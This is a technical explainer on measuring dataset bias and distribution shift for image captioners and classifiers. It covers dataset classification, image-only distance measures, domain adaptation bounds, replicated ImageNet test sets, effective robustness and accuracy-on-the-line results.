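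To tell whether a biased corpus is making a model invent objects, a tester needs to compare scenes, because a high rate of invented objects isn't enough evidence by itself. If a model mentions a surfboard in 6 percent of beach pictures without one, but in only 0.1 percent of street pictures without one, the beach is acting as a cue. This test applies the negative-set experiment to captions, and people outside the company can run it without knowing the training data. In 2025, people who compared multimodal models' descriptions for Cheng and colleagues noticed that the models had trouble with unusual scenes. One would expect this if such cues still matter, though unusual scenes may also be hard for other reasons.

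The tester still has to guess which cues to try. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) automates this step for labelled image datasets. The program breaks CLIP's internal representations into many visual concepts, such as a turtle's shell or a sandy background. It hides each concept in the images of a class, or shows it alone, and measures how the match between image and label changes. It counts a concept as a bias if the concept matters little to the match but appears unusually often with the class. In ImageNet, for example, about 75 percent of the leatherback turtles are on beaches and only 15 percent are underwater.

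The result suggests testing a captioner on images of turtles underwater. But the program might overlook some biases because it relies on CLIP to decide what is essential. If CLIP strongly associates turtles with sand, hiding the sand will weaken the match, and the program may classify the sand as essential to a turtle.

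## Measuring how much two image collections differ

A tester often has thousands of images from a new source but no reference captions or graded machine captions for them. It would save a lot of work if the images alone could show how far the source is from the training corpus and how large a drop in score to expect. Several measures that use only the images are very good at detecting differences, but they are much worse at predicting how those differences will affect a score.

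### Naming the corpus

Torralba and Efros used a game called "Name That Dataset", in which they trained a simple linear classifier to predict which of twelve object recognition collections an image came from. They trained it on 1,000 images from each collection. It was right for 39 percent of new images, compared with 8 percent for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

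A classifier can tell which collection an image came from partly because some collections focus on street scenes and others on single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars cropped from images in five collections. The classifier still named the right collection 61 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Caltech-101 showed cars mostly from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe.

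Researchers now call this test "dataset classification." If two collections were random samples from the same source, no classifier could reliably beat guessing on new images, so a classifier that clearly does shows that the collections differ. The test does not show how they differ or whether the difference affects a captioning model.

In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the test with three far larger corpora. YFCC has 100 million images from Flickr, CC has 12 million image-text pairs from the web, and DataComp has a billion pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A neural network trained on a million images from each corpus correctly identified the source of 84.7 percent of new images, compared with the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. Twenty researchers with a machine learning background averaged 45.4 percent, although they could browse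 the labelled training images without a time limit.

Liu and He also tried every combination of three corpora out of six. Accuracy ranged from 62.8 percent for CC, DataComp and LAION (another corpus from Common Crawl) to 92.7 percent for YFCC, CC and ImageNet.

As a control, they randomly split YFCC into three parts and trained a network to tell the parts apart. The network could memorise a small training set perfectly, but it classified only about 33 percent of new images correctly. The 84.7 percent must come from real differences between the corpora.

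The result also depends on how much data the classifier is trained on. With 10,000 training images per corpus instead of a million, accuracy was 72.4 percent. Dataset classification accuracies are comparable only if the classifiers had similar training.

### The resolution objection

A classifier might recognise a corpus by its subjects, or by technical traces such as the way a website compresses its pictures. Liu and He tried to rule out the second explanation by damaging all the training and test images in the same way. Accuracy was still 75.1 percent with heavy noise, 78.1 percent with heavy blur and 68.4 percent with images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that the classifier used more than technical traces.

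Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) disagree in *What Are We Really Measuring?* They noticed that the corpora's images differ in original size, with DataComp images typically about 100 pixels across and CC images about 640. A neural network usually needs all its images at one size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so a program enlarges the small ones and shrinks the large ones. Both operations leave traces that a classifier can use to tell the collections apart without recognising anything in the pictures.

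They tested this in three ways:

- **Textures without content.** They generated 1,000 meaningless patterns at 100 by 100 pixels and 1,000 at 640 by 640, and gave them to a classifier trained on the real images. It assigned 808 of the small patterns to DataComp and 510 of the large ones to CC.
- **Resizing in two steps.** They shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 by 224, so that all images had a similar history. Accuracy fell from 84.2 to 70.9 percent. Two other networks lost 13 and 18 points.
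- **Residual images.** They shrank each image, enlarged it again and subtracted the result from the original, which leaves only what resizing destroys. A classifier trained on these residuals reached 88.5 percent, more than with the images themselves.

The textures show that original size influences the classifier when a picture contains nothing else, but not how much it does so for a picture of a wedding or a coffee mug.

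Two-step resizing comes closer to measuring how much the traces contributed, but it also removes fine detail and may leave some traces behind, so the 13-point fall is only a rough guide. The remaining 70.9 percent accuracy is still more than twice the rate for guessing, which suggests that the traces don't account for all of it. Liu and He's test at 32 by 32 pixels also suggests this, because shrinking images that much removes most of the detail that distinguishes a large original from a small one.

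The residuals are the weakest of the three because they make a picture's original size easier to see than it is in an ordinary resized image. A picture that started out smaller than 224 pixels loses almost nothing when resized, so its residual is nearly blank, while a large photograph leaves dense, fine lines.

### What clustering can miss

Saleknia and Sabokrou propose replacing the classifier with a method that groups images without using the corpus names. They convert each image to a vector with DINOv2, a network trained without labels to give altered copies of an image the same vector. They compress each vector to 20 numbers and sort the images into three groups of similar ones. They then match each group to one of the three corpora, choosing the pairing that puts the most images with their own corpus. Only 47.0 percent of images were in the group paired with their own corpus. They conclude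 that the corpora differ far less in content than earlier work suggested.

Clustering can fail to separate two corpora whose content differs, because clusters form around whatever varies most, which may not be what distinguishes the corpora. Suppose half the photographs in each corpus show people, and this is the most visible division among them. Suppose also that 80 percent of the photographs in the first corpus are outdoors, compared with 20 percent in the second. Two clusters would separate pictures with people from pictures without, and would match the corpora 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. A classifier that used only content, in this case whether a photograph was indoors or outdoors, would identify the right corpus 80 percent of the time.

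They define the difference in content as how well the best possible classifier could identify an image's corpus from content alone. Matching clusters to corpora also gives a classifier, but one that nobody trained for this task. If the clusters reflect only content, 47 percent is therefore a minimum for the difference they want to measure, and the true value could be much higher.

They checked that the method finds groups where groups exist. On CIFAR-10, a collection of ten kinds of object, it matched 81.8 percent of images. But each CIFAR-10 class contains one kind of object, whereas a corpus mixes many, and two corpora can contain the same kinds in very different proportions.

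A linear classifier trained on the same DINOv2 vectors identified the right corpus 66.9 percent of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from traces of how the images were processed. When Saleknia and Sabokrou enlarged DataComp images with a program that adds plausible detail, a linear classifier could tell the new versions from the originals 76.6 percent of the time. Clustering scored 50.0 percent, the same as guessing, which they count in its favour. But the two versions of a picture show the same subject, so they tend to land in the same cluster. Clustering would just as easily miss a real difference in content if it were smaller than the main divisions between subjects.

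### Differences that remain in a description

*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) describes a better test, which replaces the original pixels of images from YFCC, CC and DataComp with simpler forms and trains a new classifier on each form. Guessing would again give 33.3 percent accuracy.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original images | 82.0% |
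| Images compressed and rebuilt by a neural network | 77.4% |
| Outlines of the objects | 73.2% |
| A map of what each pixel belongs to (sky, wall, building) | 69.8% |
| A paragraph describing the image | 66.1% |
| One sentence describing the image | 63.8% |
| A list of the objects present | about 52% |
| The average colour of the image | 48.5% |

The two rows for descriptions matter most for captioning. LLaVA 1.5, a multimodal model, wrote the descriptions, and the classifier received only the text, so it could not detect pixel patterns or compression directly. Such traces could still have an indirect effect, for example if LLaVA described soft images differently, but this is unlikely to explain a result 30 points above guessing. Saleknia and Sabokrou criticise Zeng and colleagues for treating high accuracy as evidence of different content. Their objection is reasonable for the images, and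 perhaps for the outlines, but it hardly applies to the descriptions.

Resizing traces therefore explain part of the 84.7 percent, and subject matter alone is enough to identify the right corpus in nearly two out of three cases. The list of objects does worse than the sentence, probably because it leaves out settings, actions and composition.

YFCC has many outdoor scenes and groups of people. CC has more rooms, clothing and formal events, and DataComp has many single products on plain backgrounds, along with logos and other graphics. Zeng and colleagues attribute some of these differences to how people built the collections. YFCC's images come from Flickr, where users upload personal photographs and landscapes, while DataComp's makers kept images that resembled those in ImageNet, which tend to show one object. Saleknia and Sabokrou found similar themes in the images that their clusters matched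 correctly.

Such a list can be more useful to a tester than the accuracy figure. For example, if a captioner learned mainly from pictures like DataComp's, the test should include pictures of crowded streets.

### Why traces can matter too

Technical traces can themselves cause a drop in score, though both sides of this dispute treat them as a nuisance that hides the real difference. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisible Shortcuts* that traces correlate with the subject of an image. In a version of LAION, pictures with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and photographs of birds have different exposure times from photographs of kitchens. A network that learns to match images with captions can use such traces as a clue to the subject.

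To test whether networks do this, Stojnić and colleagues re-saved ImageNet's training images with 22 compression settings. They assigned one setting to each class of object and varied how often its images received that setting. As the link between setting and class became stronger, the networks got worse at recognising objects in the original test images but better at recognising them in test images with the same link. On a test split of the home corpus, networks that relied on compression settings would have scored higher, just as a captioner does when it mentions a boat whenever there is water.

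The natural link between camera settings and subjects is weak in ImageNet and may have little practical effect there, since weak artificial links caused no noticeable loss. Links in LAION may matter more. Stojnić and colleagues drew three sets of 6.4 million images from LAION and trained a network on each. Object recognition was best with the set that had the weakest link and worst with the set that had the strongest.

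A tester who wants to compare subjects should still remove as many traces as possible by first giving all images the same size and compression. To check for remaining traces, the tester can train a classifier on small patches of blank background. Erukude (2024), in *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, did this with patches of 20 by 20 pixels. He applied the method to classes of object, but it would work for corpora as well. If the classifier can identify the corpus from a patch of bare wall, it is using something other than the subject of the photograph.

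### Turning the difference into a distance

An accuracy can be converted into a distance. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, use a classifier that separates two equally large samples. If $e$ is its error rate on new images, the proxy A-distance is

$$\hat d_A = 2(1 - 2e)$$

The formula compares the shares of each corpus's images that the classifier assigns to the first corpus. If the error rate $e$ is the same for both corpora, these shares are $1 - e$ for the first corpus and $e$ for the second. The difference is $1 - 2e$, and the distance is by convention twice that. A classifier that only guesses gives a distance of 0, one with 85 percent accuracy gives 1.4, and a perfect one gives 2. The formula applies only to two corpora, so it cannot be used with Liu and He's 84.7 percent, which is for three.

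Other distances need no classifier. A pretrained network turns each image into a vector of features, and a formula compares the two clouds of vectors. The Fréchet distance, familiar from tests of image generators, reduces each cloud to its mean $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025) uses it to compare two sets of images:

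$$d_F^2 = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_0 + \Sigma_1 - 2(\Sigma_0\Sigma_1)^{1/2}\right)$$

Optimal transport compares the clouds in full, by finding the cheapest way to match the points of one with the points of the other. *Appreciate the View* (2025) gives the version that uses squared distances as the cost:

$$W_2^2 = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, \lVert u - v \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

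Here $\pi$ is a way of matching the two clouds, and $u$ and $v$ are the feature vectors in a matched pair, one from each corpus. If both clouds have the shape of a bell curve, this equals the Fréchet distance, but otherwise the two can differ. Suppose a single feature is always $-1$ or $+1$ in one corpus, equally often, and follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in the other. The means and variances are the same, so the Fréchet distance is 0, but the squared transport distance is about 0.40. The Fréchet distance could therefore fail to distinguish a corpus that is half close-ups and half landscapes from one made up mostly of medium shots.

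These figures mean little by themselves, so *VIBE* (2025) compares each distance between two collections with the distance between two samples of the same collection. *FRAMES-VQA* (2025) reports distances that are hard to judge without such a comparison. It uses maximum mean discrepancy, which adds up the average similarity within each of two sets and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. On image features from a pretrained model, photographs from VizWiz are 23.75 away from those in VQAv2, a set of questions about COCO photographs. Images from TextVQA, which contain text, are 22.47 away from the VQAv2 photographs.

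By the same measure, however, VQAv2 is 20.15 away from itself, probably almost entirely because of the sample size. If the calculation also compares each image with itself, each of the two samples of 1,000 images adds 1/1,000 to the result. Together they add 20 to the published figures, which are multiplied by 10,000. The useful comparison is therefore how far each dataset exceeds 20.15, which is 3.60 for VizWiz and 2.32 for TextVQA.

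The choice of network matters as much as the choice of formula. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) examines whether the features of common networks contain information about compression, resizing and 88 camera models. If a network's features do, the measured distance between two collections can be large because their images were taken with different cameras.

### What a distance implies about errors

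Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved how such a distance limits the error on new data. Their theorem covers yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an image contains a dog. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that a learning method can produce, and $h$ one of them. Its error rate is $\varepsilon_S(h)$ on the source of the training data and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ on the new source. Leaving out a term for the limited size of the samples, the bound is

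$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

The distance in the middle depends on how often two classifiers from $\mathcal{H}$ disagree. It is twice the largest change in their rate of disagreement from one source to the other:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = 2\sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left| \Pr_S[h \ne h'] - \Pr_T[h \ne h'] \right|$$

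The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total error on both sources that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can reach.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be that best joint classifier. On the new source, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the new source at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ more often than on the old source. On the old source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$ of the time. Adding these up gives the bound, where $\lambda$ is the sum of $h^*$'s errors on the two sources.

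The bound only limits how large the error on the new source can be. For a classifier with an error rate of 10 percent on its original source, a distance of 1.4 and a $\lambda$ of 5 percent, the theorem allows an error of up to $0.10 + 0.70 + 0.05 = 0.85$ on the new source, so errors of 12 percent and 80 percent are both consistent with it. If the 1.4 is a proxy A-distance, the error could exceed even 85 percent, because the proxy tends to be smaller than the distance in the theorem. Ben-David and colleagues do not use their own figures as estimates of error either.

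A large distance may also cause no drop in a captioner's score. If every image in a copy of COCO has a small mark in the corner, a classifier can separate the copy from the original perfectly, which gives a proxy distance of 2. But a captioner that doesn't use the corner produces the same captions for both.

Conversely, if two corpora contain the same photographs with different styles of caption, every distance between the two sets of images is zero, but a captioner trained on one corpus will score badly against the references of the other. The difference in caption style appears in the theorem's $\lambda$ term, which nobody can calculate without labels from the new source.

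### Distances and actual drops

Evidence is mixed on whether distance predicts error in practice. Ben-David and colleagues found that the proxy distance between kinds of product review correlated well with the loss from training on one kind and testing on another. Liu and He's corpora fit this pattern in part. The four combinations that were hardest to classify all contained both DataComp and LAION, and a network trained on either of these did almost as well on the other as on the one it was trained on.

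A distance between two image collections is the same in both directions, but the drop in a model's performance often depends on which collection it was trained on. A single distance cannot predict both drops when they differ. Liu and He trained networks to recognise altered copies of the same image and measured their loss, where lower is better. On DataComp's images, a network trained on YFCC had a loss 0.90 higher than one trained on DataComp. On YFCC's images, the network trained on DataComp had a loss only 0.46 higher than the one trained on YFCC.

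The drop in accuracy on a new collection can also differ between objects. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues, 2015) compares ETH80, which shows toys photographed in a laboratory, with MSRCORID, which shows real objects. A classifier can tell the two collections apart with almost no errors. A car detector trained on ETH80 had an average precision of 100 on ETH80 and 93.5 on MSRCORID, while a cow detector trained with the same features fell from 91.9 to 4.1. Tommasi and colleagues suggest that cows are harder because they vary more in appearance. Knowing that the collections were easy to tell apart would not have helped anyone predict which detector would fail.

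The distance also depends on the features, and bad features can make it small. Ben-David and colleagues trained a program on financial news to label words by part of speech, then tested it on biomedical abstracts, using three different representations of the words.

| Representation of the words | Proxy A-distance | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|
| All the original features | 1.796 | 25.3% |
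| Random combinations of the features | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Combinations chosen to behave alike in both sources | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The random combinations cut the distance between the two sources to an eighth of what it was with the original features. But they also discarded information the program needed to label words, even in financial news, and the error more than doubled.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) ran a broader test in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*. They measured how far artificial damage, such as blur, moved images from ImageNet, and fitted a line that predicted the loss of accuracy from the distance. They then applied the line to new sources, including video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. The Fréchet distance, maximum mean discrepancy and the classifier-based distances all failed to predict the loss reliably there, although most had been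 informative about other kinds of artificial damage. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a study of programs that recognise machine-written text, reports that a larger distance went with a smaller drop in performance on all three distances it tried.

Guillory and colleagues predicted the change in accuracy from the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer. They subtracted the average confidence on the new images from the average on the home images. If average confidence falls from 85 to 70 percent, the simplest prediction is that accuracy will also fall by 15 points. The prediction can be good even if the classifier is overconfident on both collections, because much of the excess cancels in the subtraction. This method nearly halved the error in predicting accuracy on the natural shifts compared with the other methods.

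The measure needs no labels, so a tester could try it on the probabilities that a captioner gives to its words. However, Guillory and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and a captioner can also be confident in a wrong word because it fits the words before it, as when one described a shotgun as a baseball bat. Low confidence, or a large distance from the training images, is therefore a good reason to have people grade some captions from a source first, but sources with high confidence still need some grading.

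## Comparing systems under distribution shift

A distance between two image collections is the same for every captioner, so it cannot help a user choose between two captioners. The user needs their scores on the outside images, and even those are ambiguous. The captioner with the higher outside score may lose less when the images change, or it may be better on all images, including those from its home corpus. Distinguishing these explanations requires scores from many systems. Most of the evidence comes from image classification, where researchers have run hundreds of systems on the same test images.

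### The rebuilt ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets

By 2019, researchers had been comparing classifiers on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether the scores held on new images that were as similar to the old ones as they could make them. They took images from the original sources, gave the people checking the labels the original instructions, and assembled 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

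"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" reports that every classifier tested did worse on new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the classifiers' ranking by accuracy hardly changed.

| Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
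| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10: cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

Recht and colleagues split the change in a classifier's error rate $L$ into three parts. Let $S$ be the old test set, $S'$ the new one, and $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ the processes that produced them:

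$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'})$$

A system's score can drop on a new test set for three reasons. The first is repeated use of the original test set. Developers who try many settings and keep whatever scores best will end up with some that merely suit those particular images. The second is that people chose the images for the two sets differently. The third is sampling error, which is at most about one point for 10,000 images.

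Recht and colleagues found that one extra point on the old images went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. Repeated use of the old images should have inflated the later classifiers' scores most, because their developers had the most earlier results to build on. One extra point on the old images would then have gone with less than one on the new images. The finding rules out this most worrying form of the problem, though Recht and colleagues concede that repeated use could have inflated every classifier's score by the same amount.

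The choice of images had a large effect. The makers of ImageNet had shown workers a grid of pictures and asked them to click on those containing a given object, such as a goldfish. Recht and colleagues did the same and recorded what share of workers selected each picture. They then built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures.

| How they chose the images | Average share of workers who selected an image | Average change in accuracy |
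|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set's shares | 73% | -11.8 points |
| At random from images with a share of at least 70% | 85% | -3.2 points |
| Images with the highest shares | 93% | +2.1 points |

The 14-point range is about as large as the difference between the best and worst convolutional networks they tested from the years after AlexNet.

A later correction makes the choice of images look even more important. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) noticed that the matched test set did not really match. They explain the error with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips each coin ten times and discards every fair coin that lands tails at least once. The remaining coins all have the same record, but each fair coin still has only a 50% chance of landing heads on the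 next flip.

About ten workers had judged each candidate picture, so the measured share who selected it was noisy too. The Flickr pool probably contained more doubtful pictures than ImageNet did, so a candidate with a high share was more likely to owe it to luck than an ImageNet picture with the same share. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new workers about each picture, the workers selected 85.2 percent of the original images on average and 80.7 percent of the supposedly matched ones. After correcting for this bias, the researchers could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop.

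The harder pictures were harder mainly for the classifiers. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, trained five people to sort images into all 1,000 classes. On the 590 object classes, people were 4 percent more accurate than the best classifier on the original images and 11 percent more accurate on the rebuilt set. Workers glancing at a grid may skip an awkward picture that a trained person can still name.

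A difference in image selection can lower scores by ten points, even when careful researchers tried to avoid it and did not notice it. Rankings are much more stable than scores. According to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the main classifiers of the ImageNet period kept their order even when researchers retrained them on ImageNot, a noisy collection designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible.

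### Effective robustness

If classifiers that do better on the original test set nearly always do better on new images too, a high score on new images doesn't show that a classifier is especially robust to distribution shift. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with one classifier that scores 80 percent on the original test set and 75 percent on new images, and another that scores 90 and 76 percent. The second scores higher on the new images, but its score drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

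The size of the drop is not a fair measure either, because drops tend to change with the home score. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each classifier with what is normal for its home score. They took 78 standard classifiers, trained on ImageNet without any special measures against shift, and fitted a line that predicts outside accuracy from home accuracy. If $\beta$ is that prediction, the effective robustness of a classifier $f$ is

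$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{outside}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{home}}(f)\big)$$

A classifier on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however good it is.

The line is straight only after a change of scale. Accuracy cannot go above 100 percent, so a straight line on the ordinary scale must eventually give impossible predictions, and a step from 98 to 99 percent, which halves the errors, looks the same as a step from 50 to 51. Taori and colleagues replace each accuracy $p$ with its logit, the logarithm of the odds:

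$$\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Others use the probit, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Both transforms stretch the ends of the scale in much the same way.

The next table uses invented scores for captioners, where the score is the share of captions that graders accept. For all three baselines, the odds of an acceptable caption are a quarter as high on images from outside the benchmark as on the benchmark's own images. For example, a score of 80 percent on the benchmark means odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 1 to 1, or 50 percent, on outside images. When both scores are plotted on logit scales, the baselines lie on a line with slope 1.

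| Invented captioner | Home | Outside | Predicted outside | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline 1 | 50% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Baseline 2 | 60% | 27% | 27% | 0 |
| Baseline 3 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| X | 90% | 70% | 69% | +1 |
| Y | 80% | 62% | 50% | +12 |

X and Y have similar drops, 20 and 18 points, but X scores only what its home score predicts, while Y scores well above the line through the baselines. Without the change of scale, a straight line through the baselines would predict about 60 percent for X, making X appear 10 points more robust than it is.

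X is still the better choice for someone who needs captions for these outside images, because it gets more of them right. Effective robustness is more useful to a developer, who may want to learn what Y does differently and combine that with X's strengths. With 400 outside images, the standard error of X's outside score alone is more than 2 points, so its +1 could easily be chance.

A method can also raise effective robustness by lowering a system's score at home. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in the outside score when a developer applies the method. If Y is a modified version of a captioner that scored 90 percent at home and 69 percent outside, Y scores 7 points lower outside than the original, so its relative robustness is -7 points. They found this problem among classifiers trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image.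 On a test that takes the worst result from a group of neighbouring video frames, these classifiers averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but -8.5 points of relative robustness.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers. Most techniques meant to help with shift left the classifier on the line for natural changes of image source, even when they helped with artificial damage such as blur. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small. On the dataset shifts, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 was 2.1 points above the line, and one trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below it.

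### Why the scores form a line

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each classifier $j$ has a skill $s_j$ and each image a difficulty $\tau$, and the classifier gets the image right with probability $\Phi(s_j - \tau)$. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy is

$$\alpha_j = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

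On the probit scale, accuracy on any such test set is a linear function of skill. Accuracy on a second test set is therefore a linear function of accuracy on the first:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{j,2}) = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{j,1}) + \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

A harder second test set lowers the line, and one with a wider spread of difficulty flattens it. The ranking never changes, because in this model the same images are hard for all classifiers. That may not be true of captioners. If one has learned to name jellyfish and another is better at sports, a single number can't represent the skill of either.

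In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models to find out how common such lines are. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in outside scores that the line accounts for on the probit scale.

| Home images | Outside images | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | the rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.996 |
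| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | cameras in new places | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same images with random noise | 0.44 |

Where models lay close to the line, changing their settings, training them for longer or adding more images from the home source moved them along it but not off it. Old methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line as neural networks. The line gives much more precise predictions than the distance-based bound of Ben-David and colleagues.

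Miller and colleagues found clear exceptions. Slides of breast tissue from different hospitals gave no usable line. Models with 95 percent accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored between about 50 percent, which is chance, and 95 percent on slides from a new hospital. For the wildlife cameras, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch. For images with added noise, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 images.

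Their explanation of the line also suggests when it will not hold. In a simplified setting, two classes form two round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions, and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction. A random direction in such a space is almost at right angles to the direction any classifier uses to separate the classes, so the shift hurts all classifiers about equally. But if the shift lines up with a cue that only some classifiers rely on, it hurts only those classifiers.

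*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that models' accuracies on the original and shifted test sets fall along a line because popular shifted test sets do not change misleading cues in a harmful way. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy training data and irrelevant features together can be enough to make the line slope downwards, so that the models that score best on the original test set do worst on the shifted one.

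### Averages that hide a reversed trend

When outside scores are plotted against home scores, the line can slope upwards for all outside images taken together but downwards for many of them. Suppose one classifier has a better home score than another, but scores 2 points lower on 60 percent of the outside images and 10 points higher on the rest. Its average outside score is still 2.8 points higher.

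Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups in standard benchmarks. For each benchmark, they trained about 700 to 4,200 models and recorded which outside examples each one got right. They then used a program to search for the set of outside examples, of a given size, on which accuracy had the lowest correlation with home accuracy across models. To check that the result did not depend on the models used in the search, they measured the correlation again on held-out models.

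In a benchmark of wildlife photographs, the correlation was +0.89 across all images from a new location, but -0.77 on a subset of 1,000 (about 16 percent). The other images looked like the training images, for example bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. The subset included half-hidden bobcats and infrared pictures. For chest X-rays from a new source, the correlation was +0.86 overall and -0.60 on 55,000 of the 71,433 images. Models that did better on average did worse on patients with certain conditions around the lungs and heart.

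A program that searches for a reversed group will tend to find something, so the controls matter. Random sets of images gave strong positive correlations, as the whole collection did. The images that models most often got wrong gave weak correlations, so the reversed groups are not just the hardest or mislabeled images. In one benchmark of drawings, the largest reversed group held only 6 percent of the images.

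The finding is easy to overstate. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 percent of new data. Those percentages are the sizes of the largest groups for which home accuracy and accuracy on the group had a correlation of about -0.3 or lower. At -0.3, home accuracy accounts for only 9 percent of the variation in accuracy on the group, so the best model at home tends to do slightly worse than average there but is seldom the worst. The search also needs correct answers for all the outside images, so a tester without them cannot use it.

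### The trade-off between COCO and nocaps

In captioning, even the ranking of systems by average score can change from one set of images to another. Agrawal and colleagues scored versions of two captioners on the validation images of COCO and *nocaps*. One change made the decoder, the program that picks the words, include names from an object detector. Another replaced the captioner's own word vectors with those of a pretrained language model.

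| Captioner | CIDEr on COCO | CIDEr on nocaps |
|---|---|---|
| Up-Down | 116.2 | 55.3 |
| Up-Down with detected names | 97.7 | 73.1 |
| Up-Down with detected names and pretrained word vectors | 95.4 | 74.3 |
| Neural Baby Talk | 88.3 | 53.9 |
| Neural Baby Talk with detected names | 80.2 | 61.9 |

Together, the two changes lowered Up-Down's score by 20.8 points on COCO and raised it by 19.0 on nocaps, with almost all of the gain coming from the detected names. Someone who chose by COCO score would have picked the plain version, which is much worse on nocaps. The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.1, but five closely related systems are too few to say much about captioners in general.

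The two columns use different scales, but this does not affect the order within each column. SPICE shows the same reversal, with the modified Up-Down scoring lower than the plain one on COCO (18.2 against 21.0) but higher on nocaps (11.2 against 10.1). BLEU-4 would not have shown the reversal, because the modified Up-Down scored lower on the nocaps test images too (18.4 against 19.2).

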